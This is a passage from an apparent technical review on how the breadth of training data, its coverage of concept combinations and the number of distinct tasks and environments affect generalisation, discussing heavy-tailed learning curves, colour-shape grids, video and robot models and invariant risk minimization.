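A broad source is harder to exhaust. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a very simple learner that gets an example right if it has seen one of the same kind before and wrong otherwise. If kind i has probability p_i, the expected error after n examples is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n,

which is the chance that the next example is of a kind the learner has not seen.

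If there are ten equally common kinds, the error is 0.9^n. It falls to 0.5% after 50 examples, and further examples have almost nothing to add. But suppose the kinds follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few common ones and very many rare ones, such that p_i is proportional to i^(−b) for some b above 1. After n examples, the learner has probably seen most kinds with a probability above 1/n, which are roughly the n^(1/b) most common. The remaining error is in proportion to

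n^(−(b − 1)/b).

This is a power law, like the data term of the Chinchilla formula, and it never levels off. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) draws the same contrast more generally, between exponential learning curves in uniform environments and power-law curves in environments with many rare situations.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply this idea to skills. They suppose that a network learns separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, each new skill reduces the loss by less than the one before, and the many small steps add up to a smooth curve. When they used gradients to sort a language model's predictions into skills, the frequencies roughly followed a power law with about the exponent the theory predicts, though they call this finding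 tentative.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) gives the assumption some theoretical support by deriving a power-law distribution of subtasks from a more basic model of data, although in that account networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the skill model accurately predicts how loss depends on the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* notes that the skills found from gradients often aren't ones a person would recognise, and that the theory treats skills as independent when some may depend on others.

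A heavy tail also limits what we can learn from the effective sample size. For b = 3/2, the effective number of meanings K is only about 5.7, even if there are infinitely many meanings, because the most common ones dominate the sum of squares. For r = 0.5, the formula would then cap the effective sample size at about 11. Yet Hutter's learner would keep improving indefinitely on the same data. Kazdan and colleagues derived their formula for equally common meanings. It measures redundancy in the average gradient, which can be high even while a growing sample keeps adding rare meanings.

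### When the rare cases are missing

The argument for a broad source fails if the source never produces rare cases. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in text written by language models. Generation methods often favour likely words, which can remove rare outcomes. A model trained on a limited sample will also have missed some rare kinds of case and cannot reproduce them.

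Dohmatob and colleagues use Hutter's learner and suppose that the training source contains only the k most common kinds, while the test still contains all of them. The error is then on the order of

n^(−(b − 1)/b) + k^(−(b − 1)).

The first term shrinks as the sample grows, but the second depends only on where the source is cut off. Once n exceeds about k^b, more examples hardly reduce the error. The next table shows the error from Hutter's formula for b = 3/2.

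| Training examples | Source has the 10 most common kinds | Source has the 1,000 most common kinds | Source has all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23.6% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | 23.6% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 1 million | 23.6% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 10 million | 23.6% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

With 10,000 examples, the source with 1,000 kinds looks as good as the complete one. The difference appears only in larger samples, so a small trial would not show that the source is too narrow. A test drawn from the narrow source would never show this, because it would lack the same kinds.

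The researchers observed a similar loss of scaling when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on generated text. They also trained a smaller transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large divisors are rare, since the chance that two random numbers have a greatest common divisor of g is proportional to 1/g². A model trained on original examples learned new divisors in bursts as its data grew, but one trained on examples generated by another model stopped improving and failed to learn some of the divisors that the model trained on original examples had learned.

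Adding original data can end the plateau. If a share s of the examples comes from the full distribution, the error starts falling again after about k^b/s examples, according to the theory. With k = 1,000 and b = 3/2, k^b is about 32,000, so a 1% share of original data would end the plateau after roughly 3 million examples. This result applies when each input has one definite answer. If the answers vary randomly, the renewed improvement is less distinct.

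Learning from rare cases is harder for a neural network than for Hutter's learner, which needs only one example of each kind and has no shortcut to apply to kinds it has not seen. A network can give a confident wrong answer on an unfamiliar kind, and it may memorise the counterexamples in its training data, as the large networks did with the pictures of blonde men. So although a heavy tail ensures that a larger sample contains new kinds of counterexample, the model may not learn the intended rule from them.

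The theory also changes if kinds are built from shared parts. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a model in which data is generated by applying rules at several levels, as a grammar builds sentences. If each of v symbols can expand in m ways at each of L levels, the learning curve is S-shaped, and its steepest part comes at a sample size proportional to v × m^L. With m = 5, each added level multiplies that size by five. More data from the same source may seem to do nothing while the sample is well below that size, even though a large enough sample would help.

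Whether more of the same data can help therefore depends on how broad the distribution is. A program that fills names and numbers into a few templates soon stops producing new kinds of problems, and generating more examples won't add the cases its templates leave out. A large web crawl may keep supplying rare problems, including some on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, even though most of each new batch is redundant. Adding such problems deliberately would take far less data, but developers would have to know which ones are missing.

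## Covering combinations of concepts

Developers can list the cases missing from a training set if each case is a combination of known parts. For example, an image might combine a shape with a colour, a robot's task an object with a camera angle, and a two-step question one fact with another. Researchers can change the share of combinations covered without changing the number of examples, so they can test the effects of amount and variety separately.

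### A grid of colours and shapes

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) study images with two labelled concepts, such as colour and shape. If each concept has n values, the combinations form an n × n grid. The training set includes only k combinations for each value. With 10 colours, 10 shapes and k = 2, every colour appears with two shapes and every shape with two colours, so training covers nk = 20 of the 100 cells. The other 80 form the test set.

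Images in the same cell can differ in position, rotation or background, so a million new images of the 20 training cells would vary a great deal but leave coverage at 20%. More data would raise coverage if the source occasionally produced the other 80 cells. If those cells are equally common and together make up one image in 1,000, each has a probability of 1 in 80,000, and a sample of 240,000 images would contain about 95% of the 80 cells.

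Incomplete coverage creates shortcuts because it makes one concept a clue to the other. If all training cells are equally common, knowing the colour provides

log₂(n/k)

bits of information about the shape. For n = 10 and k = 1, this is 3.3 bits, enough to identify the shape. A network can then name the shape by looking only at the colour, and no training image contradicts this rule. For k = 2, the colour still narrows the shape down to two candidates. Only when k = n does the colour give no information about the shape.

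### More images or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to name both concepts. Their datasets ranged from simple drawings to coloured handwritten digits and computer-generated animals. For each network, they chose the stage of training at which it did best on the test, which gave it an advantage. Even so, with n = 3 and k = 2, networks that were nearly perfect on the training combinations lost between 27% and 95% of their accuracy on unseen ones. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one concept fell much less, by 3% to 17%.

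Accuracy at naming coloured digits fell by about 78%, to below the 33% expected from guessing. A network that simply failed to recognise the digits should have scored about 33%, so this one probably used the colour to rule out digits. With three colours and k = 2, each colour is missing exactly one digit in training, and that digit is always the right answer for that colour in the test images.

The researchers increased the number of training images from 7,500 to 30,000, and on two datasets up to 120,000, but the networks still lost 60% to 80% of their accuracy on unseen combinations. These runs used n = 3 and k = 1, so the two labels always went together, and the networks could not have learned from any number of images which label referred to the colour and which to the digit. A second test, on photographs of real objects with k = 2, is more informative because the labels did not always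 go together. More images of the same combinations did not help there either.

Training on more combinations helped. With 60,000 coloured digits in each case, ResNet-50 got 66.0% of unseen combinations right after training on 4 of the 10 colours for each digit, and 95.1% after training on 8. A vision transformer improved from 71.0% to 94.5%. But high coverage was not always enough. On a set of abstract shapes, ResNet-50 got only 80.1% of the remaining combinations right after training on 13 of the 14 combinations for each value.

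Raising n, the number of values, while keeping k fixed also improved accuracy on unseen combinations, even though the networks had seen a smaller share of the grid. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar result for a system that learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The system always trained on a third of the possible commands. It carried out 85.1% of the unseen commands when there were 180 possible commands, but only 29% when there were 48. The larger set gave it 60 training commands and the smaller set gave it 16, so it saw far more examples of how the words combine with the larger set. The percentage of combinations seen is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the grid.

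### When two combinations are enough

Under one condition, a classifier needs very few combinations. Before its final layer, an image network turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation. Suppose the representation of a coloured shape is always the sum of one vector for the colour and another for the shape. Then

f(red circle) = f(red square) − f(blue square) + f(blue circle).

The blue and square vectors cancel, which leaves red plus circle. Someone who had never seen a red circle could work out its representation from the other three.

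Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations are additive and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent of each other, k = 2 is enough for a linear classifier to label every unseen combination correctly. In the 10 × 10 grid, a classifier trained on 20 cells would then label the other 80 correctly.

The proof arranges the training cells in a staircase. Colour 1 appears with shapes 1 and 2, colour 2 with shapes 2 and 3, and so on until colour 10, which appears with shapes 10 and 1. After subtracting the overall average, each cell gives an equation of the form

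average representation of the cell = colour vector + shape vector.

This gives 20 equations for 20 unknown vectors. The paper treats the equations as independent, but one is redundant because summing the cells on the diagonal gives the same total as summing the others. The result still holds because the proof also defines each concept's vectors to sum to zero, which supplies the missing condition.

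The arrangement of the training cells matters as much as their number. Suppose colours 1 to 5 appeared only with shapes 1 to 5, and colours 6 to 10 only with shapes 6 to 10. Each value could still appear in two combinations, but the data would not be enough to separate the effect of colour from the effect of shape in the difference between the two halves. For the calculation to work, a chain of training cells has to connect every colour to every shape. In the 10 × 10 staircase, some unseen combinations take a chain of nine cells to work out, so small departures from additivity could accumulate.

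### Why few combinations do not produce additive features

The theorem assumes that the network already has additive representations. Training on 20 cells does little to favour them, because the loss depends only on whether the network labels those 20 correctly. It can do so by learning "red square" as a single unit, or by using the colour to narrow down the shape.

Uselis and colleagues measured how representations changed as training covered more of the grid. They first checked whether a linear classifier could read the two concepts from the representations when it had examples of every combination. They then measured additivity by R², the share of the variation in the representations that a sum of two vectors reproduces. They describe three phases:

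| Share of combinations in training | Reading the concepts from the representation | Additivity | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% accuracy | Little | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | Near-perfect | Beginning to appear | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | Near-perfect | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the network's representations contain the information needed to recognise an unseen combination, but a classifier trained only on seen combinations does not use it reliably. If the representations are additive, a classifier needs only 20% of the combinations in a 10 × 10 grid, but in these experiments the networks had to be trained on more than 75% to develop strongly additive representations. The boundaries between phases are rough, and although additivity and accuracy rose together, the experiments do not show that one caused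 the other.

A developer might avoid this problem by starting from a network already trained on a large, varied dataset. Uselis and colleagues tested pretrained image models from two families. DINO models learn from images without labels, and CLIP models learn to match images with captions. The researchers first estimated the concept vectors from two combinations per value, as in the theorem. The best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2, a later DINO model, did best on shape, size and orientation. None generalised perfectly, so their representations appear to be only partly additive.

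Next, the researchers trained small classifiers on the models' representations, using different shares of the combinations. The table gives the non-linear classifiers' accuracy on unseen combinations of the abstract shapes.

| Share of combinations used | DINO (large vision transformer) | CLIP (large vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 64% |
| 50% | 83% | 74% |
| 75% | 91% | 79% |
| 93% | 95% | 84% |

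Pretraining gave these models an advantage over networks trained from scratch, but they still needed varied examples for the new task. Their pretraining data may also have had many gaps. Uselis and colleagues found that most noun-adjective pairings were missing from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. Phrases such as "melted apple" and "tiny seat" occurred rarely or never.

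### Physics in generated video

The problem is harder for a model that generates video, because it has to predict how objects will move as well as name what is there. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained such models on simulated scenes to generate the rest of a video from its opening frame or frames.

In one set of experiments, models were trained on videos of balls moving at a constant speed, colliding or falling. Increasing the data from 30,000 to 3 million videos and using larger models reduced the error for speeds and sizes within the training range. For constant motion, the error fell from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the measurement error of 0.010. For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the largest of these models still had an error of 0.427 with 3 million videos. A smaller model's error did not fall steadily as its data grew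 a hundredfold in two steps, going from 0.433 to 0.328 and then to 0.358.

The researchers also varied the range of speeds while keeping each training set at 200,000 videos. When the training speeds were all either very low or very high, the model tended to make a ball that started at a middle speed slow down or speed up until it matched the training videos. Adding some middle speeds, without adding more videos, reduced the problem. In collisions, the model did well on missing combinations of speeds if training combinations surrounded them, but badly on combinations outside that region.

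Kang and colleagues tested combinations more directly with a second simulator. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, so there were 70 possible sets. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of these sets and kept ten others for testing. People then judged whether the generated videos looked physically wrong.

| Sets of objects in training | Training videos | Wrong on familiar sets | Wrong on new sets |
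|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos rose with the number of sets, so the experiment does not fully separate amount from variety. But all three models trained for the same number of steps, and the model trained on six sets already did well on those sets, which suggests that it needed more combinations more than it needed extra examples of each one. Model size also mattered. A smaller model trained on 60 sets made physically wrong videos for 24% of the new sets.

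The six sets were chosen to include every pair of object types, so the model had seen each pair interact. It still failed on most new groups of four. Covering all pairs can leave important gaps when the outcome depends on three or four objects at once.

Kang and colleagues also tested which of two features a model relied on when the two always appeared together in training. They trained one model on red balls and blue squares, a grid with n = 2 and k = 1. In all 1,400 tests, the model turned a blue ball into a square or a red square into a ball. In similar comparisons, the models relied on colour before size, size before speed, and speed before shape. The training data did not favour colour over shape, so this order must have come from the learner, as the argument from agreeing rules would suggest.

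Some new combinations did work. In one experiment, the training videos showed either a moving square with a stationary ball or a moving ball with a stationary square, and the model correctly predicted the motion when both moved. In another experiment, more variety made a model worse. After training on fast balls that all moved right, the model predicted that slow balls would keep moving right, though too fast. When the researchers added mirror images of the training videos, the model sometimes predicted that slow balls would reverse direction. The mirror images obeyed the same physical laws, but they gave the model more fast examples to imitate and no slow ones.

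These models had at most 456 million parameters and learned only from simple simulations, but the broader problem remains. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video generators learn patterns that usually agree with physics but do not apply physical laws as strict constraints.

### Combining two facts

Facts can also be combined. If Anna's mother is Ruth and Ruth was born in Oslo, then Anna's mother was born in Oslo. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) calls the first two facts "atomic" and the third "inferred". The researchers trained transformers from scratch on a mix of both and tested whether the models could infer new facts without writing down the intermediate step.

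The models could learn to do this, but only after training continued long past the point where they fitted the training data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. How quickly the models improved depended on the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, and only slightly on the total amount of data.

The ratio measures how many combinations the training data includes for each atomic fact. Suppose every person or place in the data has 20 facts about it. Each fact that leads to a person or place can then combine with any of the 20 facts about it, giving 20 possible inferences per atomic fact. A training set with a ratio of 3.6 would contain 18% of these inferences, and one with a ratio of 18 would contain 90%. Adding new people, with atomic and inferred facts in the same proportion, would make the dataset larger without changing the ratio.

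*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) gives approximate thresholds for small GPT-2-type transformers. Models began to generalise slowly at a ratio of about 3.6 and needed a ratio of up to 18 to generalise faster. These figures depend on the architecture, so they are not a general target for training data. Yao and colleagues also found that the total amount of data matters as the number of inference steps increases, so the result for two-step inference does not mean that the amount is irrelevant.

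### Merging datasets that do not overlap

Combining datasets from different sources to get more variety can introduce shortcuts that none of them has alone. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes recorded by different laboratories with their own robots, cameras, rooms and tasks. They found little variety within most parts of the collection and little visual overlap between the parts.

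They then tested three robot models trained on this collection. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection, the models instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from another part. The models had apparently chosen a task based on how the scene looked and ignored the instruction.

To explain this, Xing and colleagues consider two equally large datasets that share neither tasks nor camera angles. The camera angle then identifies the dataset, which provides one bit of information about the task. They divide this by the average entropy of the tasks and camera angles in the merged data (entropy measures variety in bits). The result is

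4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of four entropies, one for the tasks and one for the camera angles in each dataset. With one task and one camera angle per dataset, C is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the camera angle completely determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles per dataset, C is 8 and the ratio falls to one third.

More variety within each dataset therefore makes the correlation relatively weaker, but the camera angle still identifies the dataset and still provides one bit. Overlap between the datasets can remove the clue itself. If O measures the overlap, from 0 for none to 4 for complete overlap, the ratio is at most

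(4 − O) / (C + 4 − O).

With complete overlap, the ratio is zero.

An experiment with a real robot arm shows that little overlap may be needed. The researchers fine-tuned π₀, a model pretrained on large amounts of robot data, on two sets of demonstrations. One showed the first object from camera angle A, and the other the second object from angle B. When they swapped the angles, the model succeeded only 20% of the time and often went for the wrong object. After they added demonstrations of a third object from both angles, the success rate on the swapped pairs rose to 75%, and the model no longer chose objects by camera angle.

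The third object connected the two datasets. In the additive picture, it supplies the missing link in the chain:

second object from A = second object from B − third object from B + third object from A.

None of the added demonstrations showed either swapped pair, so the model didn't need training on the combinations it had failed on. The new demonstrations also increased the amount of data, and the experiment had no control with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original pairs. In another version, the researchers used an image model to generate views of each scene from the other camera, which raised the success rate to 55%.

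Simulations showed a similar effect. Greater variety within each dataset and smaller differences between datasets generally made models less likely to follow the camera angle, though a model without language input did not benefit from more varied object positions. In another experiment, the researchers increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, so that each angle identified a single task. One model's success on new pairings fell to zero.

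Xing and colleagues conclude that adding more data with the same divisions can make generalisation worse. Their controlled experiments support the mechanism but used small datasets. The tests on models trained on Open X-Embodiment show that those models take shortcuts, but not which features of the collection cause the shortcuts.

### The argument that scale is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that neural networks without any special architecture learn to handle new combinations when the data and the model are large enough. The first version of the paper had a stronger title, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.

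Their main experiments use artificial tasks built from M modules, each a matrix of weights. To create a task, the researchers choose up to K modules, multiply each by a number between 0.5 and 1, and add them together to form a small network. A second network must learn to reproduce the small network's output, given an input and a description of the task. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways of choosing three, even before varying the multipliers.

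In these experiments, "scaling data" means adding distinct tasks, which Redhardt and colleagues did by increasing M or K, or by holding back a smaller share of the combinations for testing. They drew new examples throughout training, so networks had a practically unlimited supply for each task, but networks trained on too few tasks still did poorly on new combinations. This is consistent with Uselis and colleagues' finding that adding images of the same combinations did not help.

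Given enough tasks, with 16 modules and K = 3, the networks' predictions explained between 95% and 100% of the variation in the outputs of unseen tasks, whichever of six methods the researchers used to describe the tasks. Larger networks generalised better, although they could also have memorised more. The researchers prove that a network can represent all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M, while memorising every combination would take exponentially more capacity. They do not prove that training will find such a solution.

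The result also depends on which combinations the training data includes. Redhardt and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them while holding back the same share:

- Leaving out every task that used one particular module prevented the networks from generalising well to tasks with that module.
- Dividing the modules into two groups that never appeared together also caused failures. The researchers prove that different sets of modules can produce identical training data in this case, so more examples cannot show which set is right.
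- Using a few modules much more often than the others did no harm.
- Including some modules in only about one training combination each noticeably reduced performance.

The additive calculation also requires the first two conditions. Every colour and shape must appear somewhere in the training cells, and those cells must connect them. The fourth result shows that these conditions may not be enough for a neural network, because it can memorise a module that appears in only one combination.

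Studies still disagree somewhat about how much of the grid a network needs. Uselis and colleagues saw strongly additive representations only above 75% coverage. Redhardt and colleagues found that the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so the required share falls as the number of possible combinations grows. Some of the difference may come from the size of the grids, since Uselis and colleagues also got better results with more values per concept. Their task was also harder, because their networks had to learn the concepts from pixels, whereas Redhardt and colleagues gave theirs a description that fully specified each task.

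*-CFQ* (2020), an earlier language study, tested models on converting questions into database queries when the questions combined familiar parts in new ways. Here too, larger training sets kept reducing errors, but the task remained difficult at every training size. New training questions can also bring new combinations, so this result does not show that repeating the old combinations would have reduced errors.

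Redhardt and colleagues could check their conditions because they built the modules themselves. They point out that nobody knows the full process that generates most real data, and that finding training distributions that meet such conditions is an open problem. A developer can show a robot each object from several angles, but it is much harder to list the parts of a mathematical proof or legal argument and check which combinations are missing.

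## How many distinct tasks are needed

Developers who cannot list every combination they need can still try to estimate how many different tasks their training data should contain. In each of two small synthetic settings, researchers have found that models learn to solve new tasks once the number of distinct training tasks passes a threshold. Nobody has shown that either threshold applies to large language models trained on real tasks.

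### Four hundred rewriting rules

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, trained small transformers to rewrite strings of letters. Each input contains a rule and a string, and the model has to apply the rule at the first place it fits. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". Each rule counts as a separate task, but they can all be solved by the same procedure of finding the rule's left side in the string and replacing it with the right side.

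Each training set contained one million examples, split evenly among I rules, so a set with more rules had fewer examples of each. The models had six layers and learned only from these examples. The test used 100,000 examples with rules the models had not seen.

Every model was trained on one million examples in total, so models with fewer rules had more examples of each. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with over 3,000 examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 rules or more always did, with at most 1,000 examples of each. The change was sharp and came at around 400 rules, or 2,500 examples of each. The experiment does not show whether 300 rules would be enough with a total of one hundred million examples.

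In a second version of the task, between 10% and 50% of the strings did not contain the left side of the rule, and the model had to return those strings unchanged. When given an unfamiliar rule, models trained on too few rules returned every string unchanged. Copying is easy to learn, since in a training set with 100 rules where 10% of the strings need no change, it is about 11 times as common as any one rewriting rule. The models again needed about 400 rules to do better, and the share of unchanged strings made little difference.

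The researchers offer no theory of why the threshold is where it is, as they acknowledge in an earlier version of the study, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024). Perhaps a model can learn a few hundred replacements separately, but when there are more, learning the general procedure is easier. Something similar happened in the copying task, where a transformer had to learn the positional shortcut again for each sequence length.

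### Many rules of one kind

The rules in these experiments were random strings of letters. Zhang, Wang and Charton also tried rules that followed three kinds of pattern: "repeated" (such as aaabbbccc), "periodic" (such as abcabcabc) and "mirror" (such as abccbaabc). The number of repeats, k, is 3 in each example. A higher k makes the rules more alike.

Models trained on one pattern with a high k could apply new rules with the same k, but got none right when k was lower or the rule had no pattern. Mixing repeated and periodic rules did not help. When mirror rules were added to the mix, the models could apply rules without any pattern, but they needed more training rules to do so. They failed with 500 or fewer and reached high accuracy with 5,000. The researchers report no other pair of patterns, so the mirror rules may have made the difference, rather than the number of patterns.

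The variety of the strings also mattered. The next table shows accuracy on unseen rules when the left side of the rule occurred between 1 and 20 times in each test string. The model still had to replace only the first occurrence.

| Occurrences in each training string | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| Always 10 | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| Always 20 | 7% | 28% | 73% |
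| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 62% | 94% | 94% |

Training on 500 rules with varied strings gave better accuracy than training on 1,000 rules with one occurrence per string. The number of rules a model needs therefore depends on what else varies in the data.

Real datasets also contain some tasks far more often than others. When the researchers made some of the 1,000 rules much more common than the rest, accuracy on new rules dropped steeply. With 10,000 or more rules, this imbalance hardly affected accuracy. They suggest that a rule barely helps if it has less than 0.1% of the examples. But models also succeeded with many thousands of equally common rules, each with a far smaller share.

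The effective number K = 1/Σw², used earlier for meanings, may describe the pattern better. If a tenth of the rules get 90% of the examples, 1,000 rules amount to about 123 equally common ones, and 10,000 rules to about 1,230. Only the second figure is above the threshold of 400.

Zhang, Wang and Charton also fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters. When trained on few rules, the model handled only the sentences that needed no change. Training on more rules improved its results, but the paper gives no threshold for this task.

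### Replacing some of the code

*Only-If* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, used more realistic data. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a language model for programming, averaged 64.2% on four coding tests after fine-tuning on 20,000 coding examples. When the researchers replaced 2,000 of those examples with general instructions, the average rose to 67.1%, slightly above the 66.4% reached with 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 brought the average back down to 64.5%. The gains are modest, and two of the four tests are stricter versions of the other two.

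They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a general language model, on UltraInteract, a collection of math, coding and logic problems. In some runs they replaced part of UltraInteract with more general instructions. The table compares UltraInteract alone with the best mixture of the same size, first on all the tests and then excluding a test of instruction following.

| Training examples | All tests: UltraInteract only | All tests: best mixture | Without instruction following: UltraInteract only | Without instruction following: best mixture |
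|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 39.1 | 44.9 | 47.3 | 51.5 |
| 40,000 | 41.0 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| 60,000 | 40.4 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| 80,000 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.6 | 51.9 |

Across all the tests combined, training on 20,000 mixed examples gave better results than training on 80,000 from UltraInteract. Zhang, Wang and Charton conclude that variety matters more than quantity, even for reasoning. Their results support this for small datasets. Without the instruction-following test, though, the best mixture's advantage shrinks from 4.2 points at 20,000 examples to 0.3 at 80,000. Picking the best of several mixtures also biases the comparison in favour of variety.

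These experiments varied the sources of the data but did not count tasks. In an algebra experiment closer to the string experiments, researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 50,000 examples of applying identities such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to longer expressions. Spreading the examples over more identities improved accuracy on identities the model had not seen.

### Recalling known tasks or solving new ones

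A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) investigated how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can learn in this way tasks that were not in its training data.

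Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. The model receives up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers x and a target y, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise. It has to predict each y from its x and the earlier examples. The training data contains M different tasks, and the test uses new ones.

A model can approach this in two ways. It can recall the M training tasks and check which of them fit the examples. The best way to do so is to average the known lists of weights, giving task i an influence in proportion to

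exp(−Sᵢ / 2σ²),

where Sᵢ is the sum of the task's squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it can work out the weights from the examples alone by ridge regression:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

X contains the inputs of the examples, y now stands for the list of their targets, and I is the identity matrix.

In a simpler case with one weight, the training tasks had weights of 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. The examples in the prompt, (1, 2) and (2, 4), fit a weight of 2. Sᵢ is 5 for the weight 1 and 45 for the weight −1, so recall relies almost entirely on the weight 1. For an input of 3, it predicts 3. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 10/5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7 for the same input, close to the true answer of 6.

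Recall has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so one would expect training to produce it. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved almost exactly like recall and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions for new tasks gradually approached those of ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the model two and four times as much data without adding any tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the model away from ridge regression and towards recall. With 32,768 tasks or more, it moved the model closer to ridge regression. More data of the same kind therefore made the model better at new tasks only when the number of training tasks was above the threshold, and made it worse when the number was below.

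Above the threshold, the model solved new tasks about as well as possible, even though recalling its training tasks would have given a lower training loss. Training loss alone does not explain which method the model learned. Training a smaller version four times as long left its threshold unchanged, so the failures below the threshold were not simply due to too little training. With too few tasks, the smaller model came closest to ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it. Longer training would have made the model worse in this case, although it helped BERT learn from rare exceptions.

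The threshold depends on the model and the task. Raventós and colleagues found that:

- The smaller model, with four layers instead of eight, needed only between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, perhaps because it could then memorise more tasks.
- Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.
- With 8, 16 and 32 weights per task, the threshold was roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 65,000 tasks.

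The last result is encouraging because the threshold only doubled each time the number of weights doubled, while the variety of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. Still, the main threshold is 40 to 80 times as high as the one for string rewriting, even though both experiments used small GPT-2-style models.

### Ruling out shortcuts by comparing sources

Research on invariant learning gives an exact count of the data sources needed, rather than the tasks. Researchers call each source an environment. They assume that the intended features have the same relationship to the answer in every environment, while spurious features, the ones behind shortcuts, have a relationship to the answer that varies. Invariant risk minimization is a method for finding features on which the same classifier is best in every environment.

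Suppose a classifier has to recognise cows in photographs from two regions. Let y be 1 for a cow and −1 for any other animal, and suppose the amount of grass, measured from its overall average, follows a normal distribution with mean m × y and variance 1. If cows and other animals are equally common, the log-odds that the animal is a cow, going by grass alone, are

2m × grass.

If m is 3 in region A and 1 in region B, the best weight for grass is 6 in A and 2 in B. No single weight is best in both, so the method has to ignore grass. Two regions are enough here, even though grass predicts cows in both.

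A second spurious feature, sunlight, could have the same variance as grass and be independent of it once y is known. In region A, m is 3 for grass and 1 for sunlight, and in region B it is 1 for grass and 3 for sunlight. Each feature's relationship to the answer differs between the regions, but in both regions their sum has a mean of 4y, a variance of 2, and therefore a best weight of 4. This makes the sum look like an intended feature. In a new region where m is −2 for grass and −1 for sunlight, a classifier that relied on the sum alone would be wrong about 98% of the time.

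More photographs from A and B would not expose the error, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data from both, but a third region can. If m is 1 for both features there, the best weight for the sum is 2 instead of 4, and no other combination of grass and sunlight works in all three regions. A third region where m is 2 for both features would not help, because the sum would again have a mean of 4y.

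Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general result for linear models. With d spurious features, the method needs at least d + 1 environments, and that many are enough except in special cases such as the unhelpful third region. If there are d or fewer environments and their means are linearly independent, some classifier that uses spurious features passes the test and makes fewer training errors than the intended one. With 100 spurious features, the method would therefore need 101 environments. An earlier count by the method's inventors depended on the size of the input, and would require almost 11,000 environments for an image with 10,000 pixels and a representation of ten features.

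The count applies only to a method that is given the environment each example comes from. Ordinary training pools the examples, and in the cow case the resulting model would use both grass and sunlight because they lower the average loss.

It also fails for non-linear models, including neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that matches the intended one on all but a tiny share of the training data and almost passes the test for invariance. In environments that differ enough from those in training, it relies on the spurious features instead. The number of samples needed to tell it apart from the intended classifier could grow exponentially with the number of spurious features. Training environments that roughly cover all the possible ones would solve the problem, but ordinary training should then work just as well.

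### Training environments for language models

In reinforcement learning for language models, "environment" usually means either a program that generates problems of one type and checks the answers, or a simulated setting in which the model uses software tools. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that people use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts at a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, or building new worlds with different rules. Only the last two give the model anything new to do.

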